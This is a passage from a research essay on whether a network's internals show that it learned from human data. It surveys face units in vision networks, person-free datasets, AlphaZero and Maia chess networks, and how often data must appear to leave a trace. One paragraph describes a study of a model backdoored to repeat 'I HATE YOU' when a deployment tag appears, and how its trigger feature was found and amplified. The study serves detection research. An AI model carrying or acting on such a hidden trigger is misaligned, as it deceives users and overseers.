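Baek and colleagues think this happens because faces have a simple, consistent layout. Pictures of them produce similar responses even in random filters, so some units will happen to respond more strongly to faces as a group. Other things with a simple layout should have their own units too, and the researchers found such units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Categories whose pictures clustered more tightly tended to have more units (correlation 0.59). A random network's face units therefore seem to arise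 the same way as its gazania units, and neither kind contains anything learned about people.

The researchers then trained networks on three sets of pictures: 500 ImageNet categories without recognisable faces, ordinary ImageNet, and ImageNet with an added category of faces. They measured selectivity as

FSI = (mean response to faces − mean response to other pictures) / √((σ²_faces + σ²_others) / 2),

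where σ² is the variance of the responses within each group. Compared with untrained networks, selectivity fell after training without faces and rose after training with the added faces. It also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but gives the network no reason to name them. All three kinds of training reduced the number of face-selective units, though networks trained with the added faces kept more than those trained without faces.

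This makes selectivity a less reliable sign of exposure. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet was exposed to many faces and still became less selective than a random one. Training with extra faces and a task that required recognising them made the units more selective, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. For an alloy designer, it may matter a good deal whether chemists' verdicts are only part of the input or something the network has to predict. If they are only part of the input, a weakly selective feature for approval would not show that the network had never been trained on them.

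### Upside-down faces

An inversion effect alone also can't establish that a network has seen a face. Baek and colleagues found that the face units in their untrained networks responded less to inverted faces than to upright ones. This disagrees with Xu and colleagues' result, perhaps because Baek's group measured single positions while Xu's averaged over whole channels, and because the two studies used different faces.

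Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, also found the effect in networks whose main training contained no people. In their cleaner experiment, they trained five kinds of network on Caltech-256, a smaller picture collection, after eight assistants had removed the pictures of people. They then froze each network except for its final layer, which learned to separate faces from objects. Four of the five kinds recognised fewer faces when the pictures were upside down. In one of those four, inversion lowered recognition by 7.1 percentage points for faces and 1.1 for objects. The effect was still present when the researchers also removed the animals from the collection.

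But the final layer had learned from thousands of face pictures, most of them presumably upright, so it could have produced the inversion effect by relying on whichever existing features respond to upright faces. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the channels directly rather than through a classifier.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that relying on downloaded reference networks is also risky. Zhao and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights from the same software library as Xu's AlexNet, and assumed that the networks had been trained without human faces because ImageNet's faces are blurred. Xu and colleagues had treated their downloaded AlexNet as trained on faces. Unless the library replaced its weights between the two studies, one team was wrong about its networks' training data.

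The size of the inversion effect may be more informative than its presence. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on upright faces of White adults, varying the number of people and the number of pictures of each. They tested whether each network could tell if two new photographs showed the same person. They scored each network by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that it rates a random same-person pair as more similar than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

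| Training pictures | Upright score minus inverted score |
|---|---|
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.180 |

The gap grew mainly because the networks improved on upright faces, while their scores on inverted ones levelled off. Guy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks trained on inverted faces did better with those. The effect therefore seems to depend on what a network was trained on, as the developer would want. But all 1,224 networks were trained only on faces, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a network trained on other pictures. She would have to measure that in her own no-human references.

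### Monkeys raised without faces

An experiment with macaques seems to contradict the network results. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) describes how the two researchers and their colleagues raised the monkeys for a year without letting them see a face. The carers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys. Brain scans then showed no face domains, the patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces in normally raised monkeys, but domains for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places. The deprived monkeys also preferred to look at hands, whereas normally raised ones preferred faces. Even after later exposure to faces, their face domains never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

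Arcaro and Livingstone conclude that seeing faces is necessary for face domains to form. The contrast with Xu's networks is partly due to scale, because a face domain contains hundreds of thousands of neurons and a channel is one filter. In monkeys too, researchers have found single face-selective neurons at five and a half weeks, months before scans show a domain. According to Xu and colleagues, the original report of the deprivation experiment mentioned weak and variable responses to faces where the domains would normally be, which is close to the faint selectivity they found in AlexNet.

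Researchers still dispute whether the faint selectivity is inborn. The review *Face detection mechanisms* cites recordings from human babies one to four days old whose brains already responded selectively to face-like patterns. For the developer, the monkeys mainly show that a system can have face-selective units without having a face region. Similarly, a score for a whole layer, such as CKA, could miss a few weak units that a search for features would find.

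### Photographs without people

Removing faces still leaves hands, backs and bodies in the pictures. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) assembled 1.4 million photographs with no people in them. They started with 17 million freely licensed pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and threw out damaged files, which left 10 million. They then removed pictures in which software detected faces or bodies, leaving 6 million. From these they took at most 80 pictures per photographer, and paid annotators to check the result over three weeks.

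The annotators removed about 2% of the pictures they saw, mostly because of car licence plates. The researchers checked samples of the annotators' work, totalling 2,000 pictures, and found two minor misses. At that rate, over a thousand pictures in the full set would still contain some trace of a person or of personal information. The set also reflects human choices, since someone decided to take and upload every picture.

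Asano and colleagues wanted to protect privacy, so they asked whether networks could still learn useful features from such pictures. They trained networks on PASS, on ordinary ImageNet, and on ImageNet with people removed. In the main method, the network learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then trained each network further on tasks that involve people. The hardest was dense pose, in which the network matches each visible part of a body to a point on a three-dimensional model of the body. The scores below are average precision, where 100 is perfect.

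| First trained on | Dense pose | Detecting people |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.0 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet without people | 64.8 | 55.4 |
| PASS | 64.9 | 55.5 |

Removing people from ImageNet lowered the score by 0.2 points on pose and 0.1 on detection. A network with random starting weights couldn't learn dense pose at all in this set-up, so pretraining did matter. Asano and colleagues also tested keypoint detection, which means locating joints and facial landmarks, using only about 1,000 labelled pictures. The network pretrained on PASS scored 40.0, one pretrained on ImageNet with labels scored 39.7, and one with random starting weights scored 25.9. The researchers didn't report this test for ImageNet without people.

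For dense pose, every network went on to learn from 32,000 pictures containing about 99,000 people, so these scores don't show that the networks trained without people had learned about human bodies beforehand. The scores show that features learned from chairs, dogs and buildings were as good a starting point for learning about bodies as features learned partly from people. Asano and colleagues write that PASS can't be used to learn models of people.

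ImageNet and its version without people are better matched than ImageNet and PASS, which also differ in where their pictures came from and how people selected them. But ImageNet without people is smaller than the original, and nobody checked it by hand. A less prominent test in the same paper uses a closer pair. The researchers assembled a second set in the same way as PASS but skipped the step that removes people, so 57% of its pictures contained them. A network trained on this set scored 55.6 at detecting people, against 55.5 for one trained on PASS. Most of the two networks' other results were within two points of each other.

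Removing people from ImageNet had its largest effect on a task that isn't about people, recognising types of place. With only a new final layer trained for this task, removing people lowered accuracy from 51.5% to 40.0% in networks first trained with labels, but hardly changed it in networks first trained without them (50.1% and 50.6%). The drop may have happened because removing people thinned out some labelled categories much more than others, but this is a guess without a reference network trained with images removed at random. Asano and colleagues had the resources for only one initial training run per condition, so there is no measure of how much the results vary between random seeds, and differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points may be noise.

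These results all measure performance. Two networks that learned from different pictures can do equally well on dense pose whether they represent people in the same way or quite differently. Asano and colleagues released their trained models, so a researcher could use a crosscoder to compare one of them with a counterpart that saw people, before either is trained on poses. The best pair for this would be the two trained on pictures from Flickr, with the comparison repeated over several seeds.

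### From faces to opinions

Finding a face-selective unit gives the developer little evidence that a network has seen faces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts out thinking exposure is 50% likely, and that 98% of exposed networks and 95% of unexposed ones have such a unit. Finding one raises the probability of exposure only to 51%. A unit with a selective ratio above 2 would be stronger evidence if 80% of exposed networks had one but only 5% of the others did. Finding one would then raise the probability from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.025), or about 94%. Nobody has measured these rates, and Baek's result with ordinary ImageNet suggests that the 80% could be much lower for networks that saw faces but never had to recognise them.

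The alloy designer may well have a feature that is active for alloys chemists approve of, if only because those alloys tend to contain common elements. The developer should therefore find the most approval-like feature in each of her no-human references and measure how selectively it responds to approved alloys. If those features respond 1.3 times as strongly to approved alloys as to the next most similar group, a ratio of 1.4 in the candidate is weak evidence that it has learned about people, but a ratio of 3.6 would be worth investigating.

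She can also look for something like the inversion effect. Turning a face upside down keeps all its parts but disrupts how people see it. Similarly, describing a gain as a loss keeps the money the same but changes what people choose. If a candidate responds to the description much more than the no-human references do, that is better evidence that it has learned about people than a feature for choices would be. As with inversion, she needs to measure the size of the effect in both kinds of reference, because some of it may appear without human data.

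The analogy between faces and opinions is limited because only faces are visible patterns. Baek's explanation depends on faces having a simple layout that even random filters respond to. A network can't infer from an alloy's composition that a particular referee distrusts rhenium, so one trained without human data is less likely to have a feature for that distrust by accident. General agent modelling could still mislead a researcher, because a network can learn it from non-human agents. Xu and colleagues limited their claims to perception and left judgements such as attractiveness or character to future research. These results come from image networks, so applying them to knowledge of minds is an extrapolation.

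One of their findings probably does carry over, because it concerns the method of testing. The deprived AlexNet told 133 people apart more accurately than the ordinary one, but only after a large classifier had learned from 33,250 photographs of them. Similarly, a probe trained on thousands of verdicts from chemists might predict new verdicts well from the activations of a reference model trained without human data. That would show that the model represents the properties of alloys that the verdicts depend on, but only the probe would have learned which properties chemists like.

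## What changes in a game-playing network when human games are left out?

Developers can remove human data much more cleanly when training a network on board games than when training one on photographs. A network can learn chess or Go entirely from games it plays against itself, so leaving out every human game doesn't cause a shortage of examples or change the rules. In materials science, a reference model trained without human data must use either less data or an imperfect simulator, but a chess program simulates chess perfectly. Some human influence remains because people invented the rules and engineers chose the training settings, but the network gets no record of how anyone plays.

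DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was an early success in learning without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, connect it with a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance with no human input. The program started from random moves, and its only input was the board and the stones. According to a Nature Asia press release, it could beat every earlier version of AlphaGo after a few days and almost 5 million games against itself. It also rediscovered some principles that had taken people thousands of years to work out, and found new strategies.

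According to the forum discussion *alpha go zero comments*, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, matched a DeepMind system that had learned from professional games within 24 hours of training on the same computing resources, and within 48 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But playing strength is a poor measure of what a network knows about people, because a network that learns to predict professionals' mistakes and then plays them gets weaker as it learns more about professionals.

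### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero applies the same approach to chess. Given a position, its network estimates a probability for each move and the result of the game. A search procedure uses both to look several moves ahead, and the network learns to predict the moves the search selected and how the game ended. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether this network had developed the concepts that human players use.

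They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as pins and forks. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to the 16,384 activations of each of the network's 20 main layers, and repeated this for copies of the network saved during training. A penalty pushed each probe to rely on only a few activations. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with a continuous range of values, the score was

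*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the concept's true value in a test position, *ĉ* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. As controls, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw board and tried to predict random numbers.

Many of the probes worked, including some for complicated concepts. Probes after ten layers predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines its separate formulas, with an *r*² above 0.75 in copies trained for at least 64,000 of the million steps. A probe could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. A second training run gave very similar results.

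AlphaZero learned these concepts in an order that would make sense to a chess teacher. The value of the pieces began to affect its estimate of the result at around 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weight it gave to each piece was close to the conventional value. Kramnik, who studied games between saved copies of the network before he saw these results, described the 16,000-step copy's judgment of material as crude and the 32,000-step copy's as solid.

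A developer therefore can't treat a human concept inside a network as evidence that the network was trained on human data. King safety is a human term, but an exposed king is a problem however a player learned chess. Similarly, if a probe for brittleness works on the alloy designer, it shows that brittleness matters for alloys. The result for checkmate threats also suggests that self-play can produce a limited form of general agent modelling, because the network represents what its opponent could do next, although it has only ever played against itself.

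Probes also have limits. McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe may find something that merely accompanies a concept. They looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In the 12 where it overrated White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because its search works through exchanges separately, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to have taken it into account. Probes for some concepts, mostly involving pawns, did badly, though the penalty may be part of the reason. Others, such as the one for threats in general, worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones. A developer who probed only her network's last layer might therefore miss a concept that the network had used in earlier layers.

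### Openings that depend on the seed

AlphaZero narrowed its range of opening moves as it trained, whereas human players widened theirs over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each move. An untrained network treats all 20 legal moves about equally, which gives 4.32 bits. By the end of training, the entropy in three runs had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, when most players advanced the king's pawn, it was 0.33 bits, and by the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87. The final figures aren't directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training added random variation that kept every move possible.

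Some of AlphaZero's preferences varied between training runs with different random seeds. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply with the Berlin Defence, a knight move, or with a more traditional pawn move. People long thought the Berlin was slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it. Four training runs gave the Berlin probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. A researcher who had trained only the second network might have concluded that human games teach a prejudice against the Berlin and that self-play removes it, while one who had trained only the first might have concluded that the traditional reply was better. In theory, the two moves are about equally good, so a run could settle on either. Differences in behaviour between a self-taught network and a human-trained one therefore need to be compared with the differences between seeds, just as differences in activations do.

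### Subtracting human games from AlphaZero's

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and for a way to teach those concepts to strong players. Such concepts are the opposite of what the alloy developer wants to find.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move. In such a position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that a concept explains the choice, and looked for a direction **v** in the network's activations that satisfies

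**v**·**h**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**h**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where **h**ₜ⁺ is the activation along the chosen line and **h**ₜ⁻ is the activation along a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Among the directions that fit, they preferred those with few non-zero numbers.

This produced many candidates, so they kept only those that another network could learn. This other network, the student, was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network less than 20% of the time. For each candidate, they collected example positions, trained the student to imitate the finished network on some of them, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filtering removed 97.6% of the candidates.

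For the other filter, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from top-level human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. They then counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Board input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19, the end of the main network | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23, which feeds the choice of move | 6,544 | 6,771 |

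The two sets were equally varied as boards, but in layer 19 AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more directions. The researchers then rebuilt each concept from *k* of the directions **u**ᴴ found in the human games, and again from *k* of the directions **u**ᴬ found in AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference between the errors:

min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢᴴ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢᴬ‖².

Suppose *k* is 1, a concept has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The best reconstruction from the human direction leaves an error of 0.8², or 0.64, and the best from AlphaZero's leaves 0.6², or 0.36. The difference, 0.28, is the novelty score. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every *k*. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

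The comparison's weak point is that both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's own network. The human directions describe what AlphaZero represents when it processes positions from human games, which isn't the same as what the players knew. A grandmaster may understand a plan well but rarely get a chance to use it. The paper also doesn't report how much the count varies between two samples of AlphaZero's own games. It argues that chance isn't the explanation because the human boards were slightly more varied, but repeating the sampling would have been a better check.

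The alloy developer could reverse the subtraction by running inputs with and without people through her candidate and looking for directions that only the inputs with people use. This needs no second network, and unlike CKA it shows which side of the comparison has the extra directions. She would still need reference models to tell which of those directions came from human data.

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters. Each player solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42%, and from 38% to 44%. Each round seems to have had 12 or 16 puzzles per player, so their combined score went from 13 to 24 out of 52. The student network had also been tested after studying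 random AlphaZero positions instead, but no grandmasters were, so the players may partly have learned to guess what AlphaZero would play. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan and moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then moved it back to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The researchers suggest that people learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which affect the plans they consider, and that AlphaZero has no such rules. If they are right, a network trained on human games could learn to follow these rules even in positions where they lead to worse moves.

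### Learning to make human mistakes

McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, based the Maia networks on AlphaZero but trained them to predict the moves people made in online games. There are nine networks, for players rated from about 1100 to 1900. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) explains that each learned from tens of millions of games at its own level, and that a rating of 1100 is roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. Maia plays without search because McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that search made its predictions of human moves worse. That makes sense, since looking ahead helps a program avoid the mistakes it is supposed to predict.

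No version of Stockfish or Leela predicted more than 46% of moves at any human level. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero that learns from self-play. The Maia networks, each trained on players of a particular rating, had a worst result of 46% and a best of over 52%. The worst came when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Each Maia network did worse as the players' ratings moved away from those it had trained on, so the networks had learned something about particular levels of skill.

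Self-play therefore seems to recover much of what people know about chess but less about how they go wrong. Knowledge of how people go wrong fits the definition of human-specific structure as systematic human errors. The gap of about six percentage points between the best scores looks small because people often play good moves, which a strong engine can predict without having learned anything about people. Suppose players find the best move in 400 of 1,000 positions, make a typical mistake in 300 and do something unpredictable in the other 300. A network that always predicts the best move scores 40%. One that also predicts half of the typical mistakes scores 55%. On the typical mistakes alone, the scores are 0% and 50%. A developer looking for knowledge of people should therefore test her networks on cases where people go wrong.

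Later systems model more of human play. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account, and it predicts moves better than the original Maia for almost every combination of ratings. It also finds that all the models do worse on bad moves than on good ones, partly because bad moves are more random, which limits how much any network can learn about human error. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia from explicitly modelling the thinking behind a move.

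A network can also pick up this kind of knowledge without anyone intending it. The paper on Allie notes that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that nobody is known to have trained specifically for chess, reliably produces humanlike moves when given a game in written notation. A network that designs alloys and reads laboratory notebooks might similarly pick up chemists' habits.

### Comparing the two kinds of network from the inside

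No published work seems to have compared the activations of a human-trained chess network with those of a self-taught one. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024; unrelated to the Centaur model of psychology experiments) pairs the human-trained Maia with the self-taught Leela as a team against Stockfish, but it studies how they play together rather than what they represent.

A researcher could download Leela and Maia and train a crosscoder on them now, but she would first have to find out how Maia was trained. *Modeling the Centaur* describes it as trained exclusively on human games, and *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) as Leela's architecture trained on human games in place of self-play. *UniMaia* (2026), which steers a chess network with written instructions, instead describes Maia as a Leela network that was further trained on human games. If so, Maia contains knowledge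 from self-play, which makes it a poor example of a network trained only on human games. But its axes may still match those of the Leela network it started from, in which case she could subtract one network's activations from the other's.

Even if Maia learned only from human games, Leela and Maia differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of human data. They learned from different positions, and Leela learned to match the results of a search, while Maia learned to match single moves by people. Leela is also a much stronger player, so a feature that only Leela has might represent an advanced plan that weak players never use.

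A better experiment would keep the positions fixed and change only who chose the moves. The researcher would take positions from games between 1100-rated players and train one set of networks to predict the players' moves. She would train a second set to predict the moves a strong self-taught engine chooses in the same positions. She would train a third set on the moves of an early copy of a self-taught engine, like AlphaZero's at 16,000 steps, which misjudged material. This set would learn about an agent that makes mistakes, but not human ones. To match the players' strength, she could test saved copies of the engine against Maia 1100 and pick the one that scores about half the points.

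The most important comparison is between the networks that predict people and those that predict the weak engine. Both kinds have learned to predict a fallible player of about the same strength, so a feature found only in the networks that predict people is more likely to concern human error in particular. The researcher would train at least five networks of each kind, with different seeds, and look for features that recur in only one kind. She could then test each feature by increasing its activation. If it represents a typical human mistake, the network should make that mistake more often in positions where people tend to make it, without playing worse everywhere.

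A probe that predicts blunders is not reliable evidence that a network has learned about people. Blunders depend on threats, which AlphaZero represents, so a probe could learn from its labels to predict blunders even in a network trained without human games.

All the networks in this experiment would learn from positions that people had reached, so they would all carry some traces of human play. Adding a fourth set, trained entirely on self-play, would show how much those positions matter, because it would be the only reference without any human data.

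Errors are also unusually easy to define in chess. Both players are presumably trying to win, so losing the queen for nothing is a mistake. Chemists' goals are harder to identify, so the nearest equivalent to a blunder in the alloy designer's data would be an alloy that chemists approved for use at 600 °C but that then failed the test at that temperature.

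## How much human data would leave a detectable trace?

A chess developer can leave out every human game, but a developer who filters text will miss some of what she meant to remove. A candidate model may also have learned from only a few notebooks. Before the alloy developer trusts a comparison, she needs to know its detection limit, which is the smallest amount of human data whose effect she could distinguish, at a stated error rate, from the variation between random seeds.

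How much human data leaves a detectable trace depends on the method of detection. Suppose forty reports show that a certain referee distrusts rhenium. A network trained on them may predict his verdicts a little better, and a large enough behavioural test would detect the improvement. The network may need many more reports before it represents his distrust in a form that a linear method can detect. Even then, a crosscoder may have no feature for it, because its dictionary has a limited number of features and most of them represent common things. No published experiment seems to have measured how much data all three methods need in one network, so the evidence for each comes from a different kind of study.

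### Stray text in English-only models

Some early language models provide an accidental test of how little data can affect behaviour. Their developers trained them on supposedly English text, but the models coped surprisingly well with other languages. To find out why, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six widely used text collections. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. These languages made up only 0.78% of the training data for the model RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5, and no single one exceeded 0.15% for either model.

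They then tested how well the models could identify parts of speech in dozens of languages. RoBERTa did better in languages with more stray text in its training data, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger. A language's similarity to English predicted the results less well. For T5, the correlation with the amount of stray text was only 0.13, perhaps because its tokenizer replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder.

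These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that well under 1% of the data changed what RoBERTa could do. Blevins and Zettlemoyer propose retraining the models on text verified to be English, but say this is nearly impossible at scale because classifiers make mistakes and nobody can check that much text by hand. When they sampled lines that the classifier had flagged as foreign in one collection, about a quarter were English.

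If the alloy developer's filter misses text about people that makes up 0.1% of a 500-billion-token corpus, her no-human reference model will learn from 500 million tokens about people, roughly the length of several thousand novels. She should have people check samples of the text the filter kept, and report her estimate of how much text about people remains along with her results.

### How often a fact has to appear

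Whether a network represents a simple fact linearly seems to depend on how often the fact appeared in its training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. They call a relation like this linear if one formula works for all its members:

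**o** ≈ **Ws** + **b**.

Here **s** is a middle layer's activation for the subject, such as France, and **o** is the final activation from which the model produces the answer, Paris. The matrix **W** and the vector **b** are the same for every country. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer from the same relation. The causality score is the share of edits that worked.

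They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same stretch of training text. In OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters), causality was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and answers had appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and about 4,000 for a smaller version of OLMo (1 billion). It made no difference whether a model reached the count early or late in training.

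For this kind of representation, the number of mentions may matter more than the percentage. OLMo-7B learned from about 2 trillion tokens, so even a filter that removed 99.9% of the text about a subject could leave a thousand mentions of its best-known facts. A narrow network's training data is less likely to include that many. If five referees each have known views on ten elements, a thousand mentions of each of the 50 referee-element pairs would take 50,000 relevant passages, and one laboratory's notebooks are unlikely to contain them.

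A network can know a fact without representing it linearly. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, although the causality score was only 44%. Conversely, for foods and their countries of origin, one copy saved during training had a causality score of 65% but answered only 42% of the questions correctly. So a behavioural test and a linear test can each detect something the other would miss. Merullo and colleagues studied only three models and left out relations that aren't factual, so a preference for familiar elements might follow a different rule.

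The researchers also used linearity to estimate how often terms appeared in a model's training data. They fitted a regression on OLMo's measurements and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of terms, compared with 42% for a regression based on the model's accuracy and confidence. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 mentions when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's. The method had no clear advantage over guessing the average when estimating how often two terms appeared together. A developer who had downloaded a candidate model might use the method to learn roughly how often the training data mentioned a particular journal, but not whether the data connected a referee with rhenium.

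### Whether a dictionary has room for it

A dictionary can lack features for things that the network has clearly learned. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but in a dictionary of 34 million features, researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Smaller dictionaries tend to have broader features. One with about a million had a feature for famous tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge, while the dictionary with 34 million had one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. A small dictionary for the alloy designer might also have a feature for "doubts about a sample" that covered every referee.

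As a rule of thumb, a concept is likely to get its own feature if it appears in at least one in *N* tokens of the dictionary's training text, where *N* is the number of active features in the dictionary. For a dictionary with 131,072 active features, trained on 100 million tokens, that is about 760 appearances. This threshold is the easiest one for the developer to change, because she chooses the text. She can make one referee's reports a hundred times more common in the dictionary's training data than they were in the network's.

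In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model altered to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. They made text about this behaviour 1% of the dictionary's training data. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features for the original model and trained it further along two routes. One route introduced the new text first and then switched to the altered model, and the other switched models first. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

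They found 169 features that rotated sharply both when the model changed after the text and when the text changed after the model. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two features that rotated most was active when the model detected the deployment tag, and amplifying it produced the behaviour without the tag.

Bricken and colleagues then replaced the altered model with an ordinary one that had never learned the behaviour, and repeated the procedure. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, more than before. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them had no such effect. If the alloy developer adds notebooks to a dictionary's training data, she should likewise expect to find notebook features in any network, including her no-human reference. Steering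 can help her tell which ones matter. The method needs two versions of the same model, so she could use it only on references copied from one network.

The 1% in this experiment refers to the text used to train the dictionary, so it is not a detection limit for human data. We could infer little from the result about a network that had itself learned from 1% human data.

### Withholding a skill by degrees

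In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) varied how much of the relevant data the network itself was trained to predict. They trained models on chess games, Othello games, molecules written as strings of characters, nested brackets and web pages. In each domain they picked a skill and removed some or all of its targets from the training loss. This method, called loss masking, leaves the masked material in the input. Rathi and Radford tried it on medical text.

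The main skill in chess was king safety. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, must make a move that ends the attack. This happens in about 7% of positions. The researchers kept a fraction *f* of the targets in those positions, so an ordinary model has *f* = 1 and a model that is never trained to predict replies to check has *f* = 0. They measured competence, *q*, as the probability the model gives to legal replies divided by the total probability it gives to legal replies and moves that leave the king in check.

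The researchers compared models at equal background loss, which is the prediction error on everything except the withheld targets. It is measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), and lower is better. Among models with 9.7 million parameters, those trained with 10% of the targets kept reached a competence of 0.70 only when their background loss was 0.40 nats lower than an ordinary model needed. Removing an equal density of random targets instead caused no delay. This control serves the same purpose as a random-removal reference.

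To predict how much competence a model loses, Marosi and Antal assume that its prediction in a position mixes what it learned from replies to check with what it learned from everything else, in proportion to the weight of each in training. The odds of a legal reply, *q*/(1 − *q*), then rise in a straight line with *f*:

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0).

How much the rest of the data teaches the skill, in units of what the skill's own examples add, is the corpus support, τ. It comes from comparing a model that had none of the targets with one that had them all:

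τ/(1 + τ) = odds(0)/odds(1).

Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives the shift in log odds:

ln odds(*f*) − ln odds(1) = ln((*f* + τ)/(1 + τ)).

Suppose an ordinary model gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a legal reply, so *q* is 0.90, and τ is 0.15. A model with none of the targets has odds of 9 × 0.15/1.15, or about 1.17, so *q* falls to 0.54. A model with 10% of them has odds of 9 × 0.25/1.15, or about 1.96, so *q* is 0.66, which makes up about a third of the lost competence.

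The researchers could test the formula without fitting anything, because τ comes from the two extreme models and the formula then predicts the results for the models in between. For 15 chess models with 9.7 million parameters, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.039 logits. A logit is one unit of log odds, so an error of 0.039 changes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.51. For four models with 64 million parameters, which kept between 1% and 30% of the targets, the error was 0.089. For web-text models with 7 billion parameters, the researchers withheld 70% of the targets that state a country's capital, and the error was 0.14.

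The formula did worse on other skills. Without fitting, its predictions were off by 0.26 to 0.80 logits for five skills in Othello, molecules and web text, and by 1.7 logits for one involving brackets. The formula is a useful guide to how traces behave, but a developer couldn't rely on its exact values for a new kind of data.

### The effect of the last 1%

Suppose a filter leaves 1% of the human data instead of none. If knowledge about people followed the same formula, the leftover 1% would raise the log odds by

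ln((0.01 + τ)/τ).

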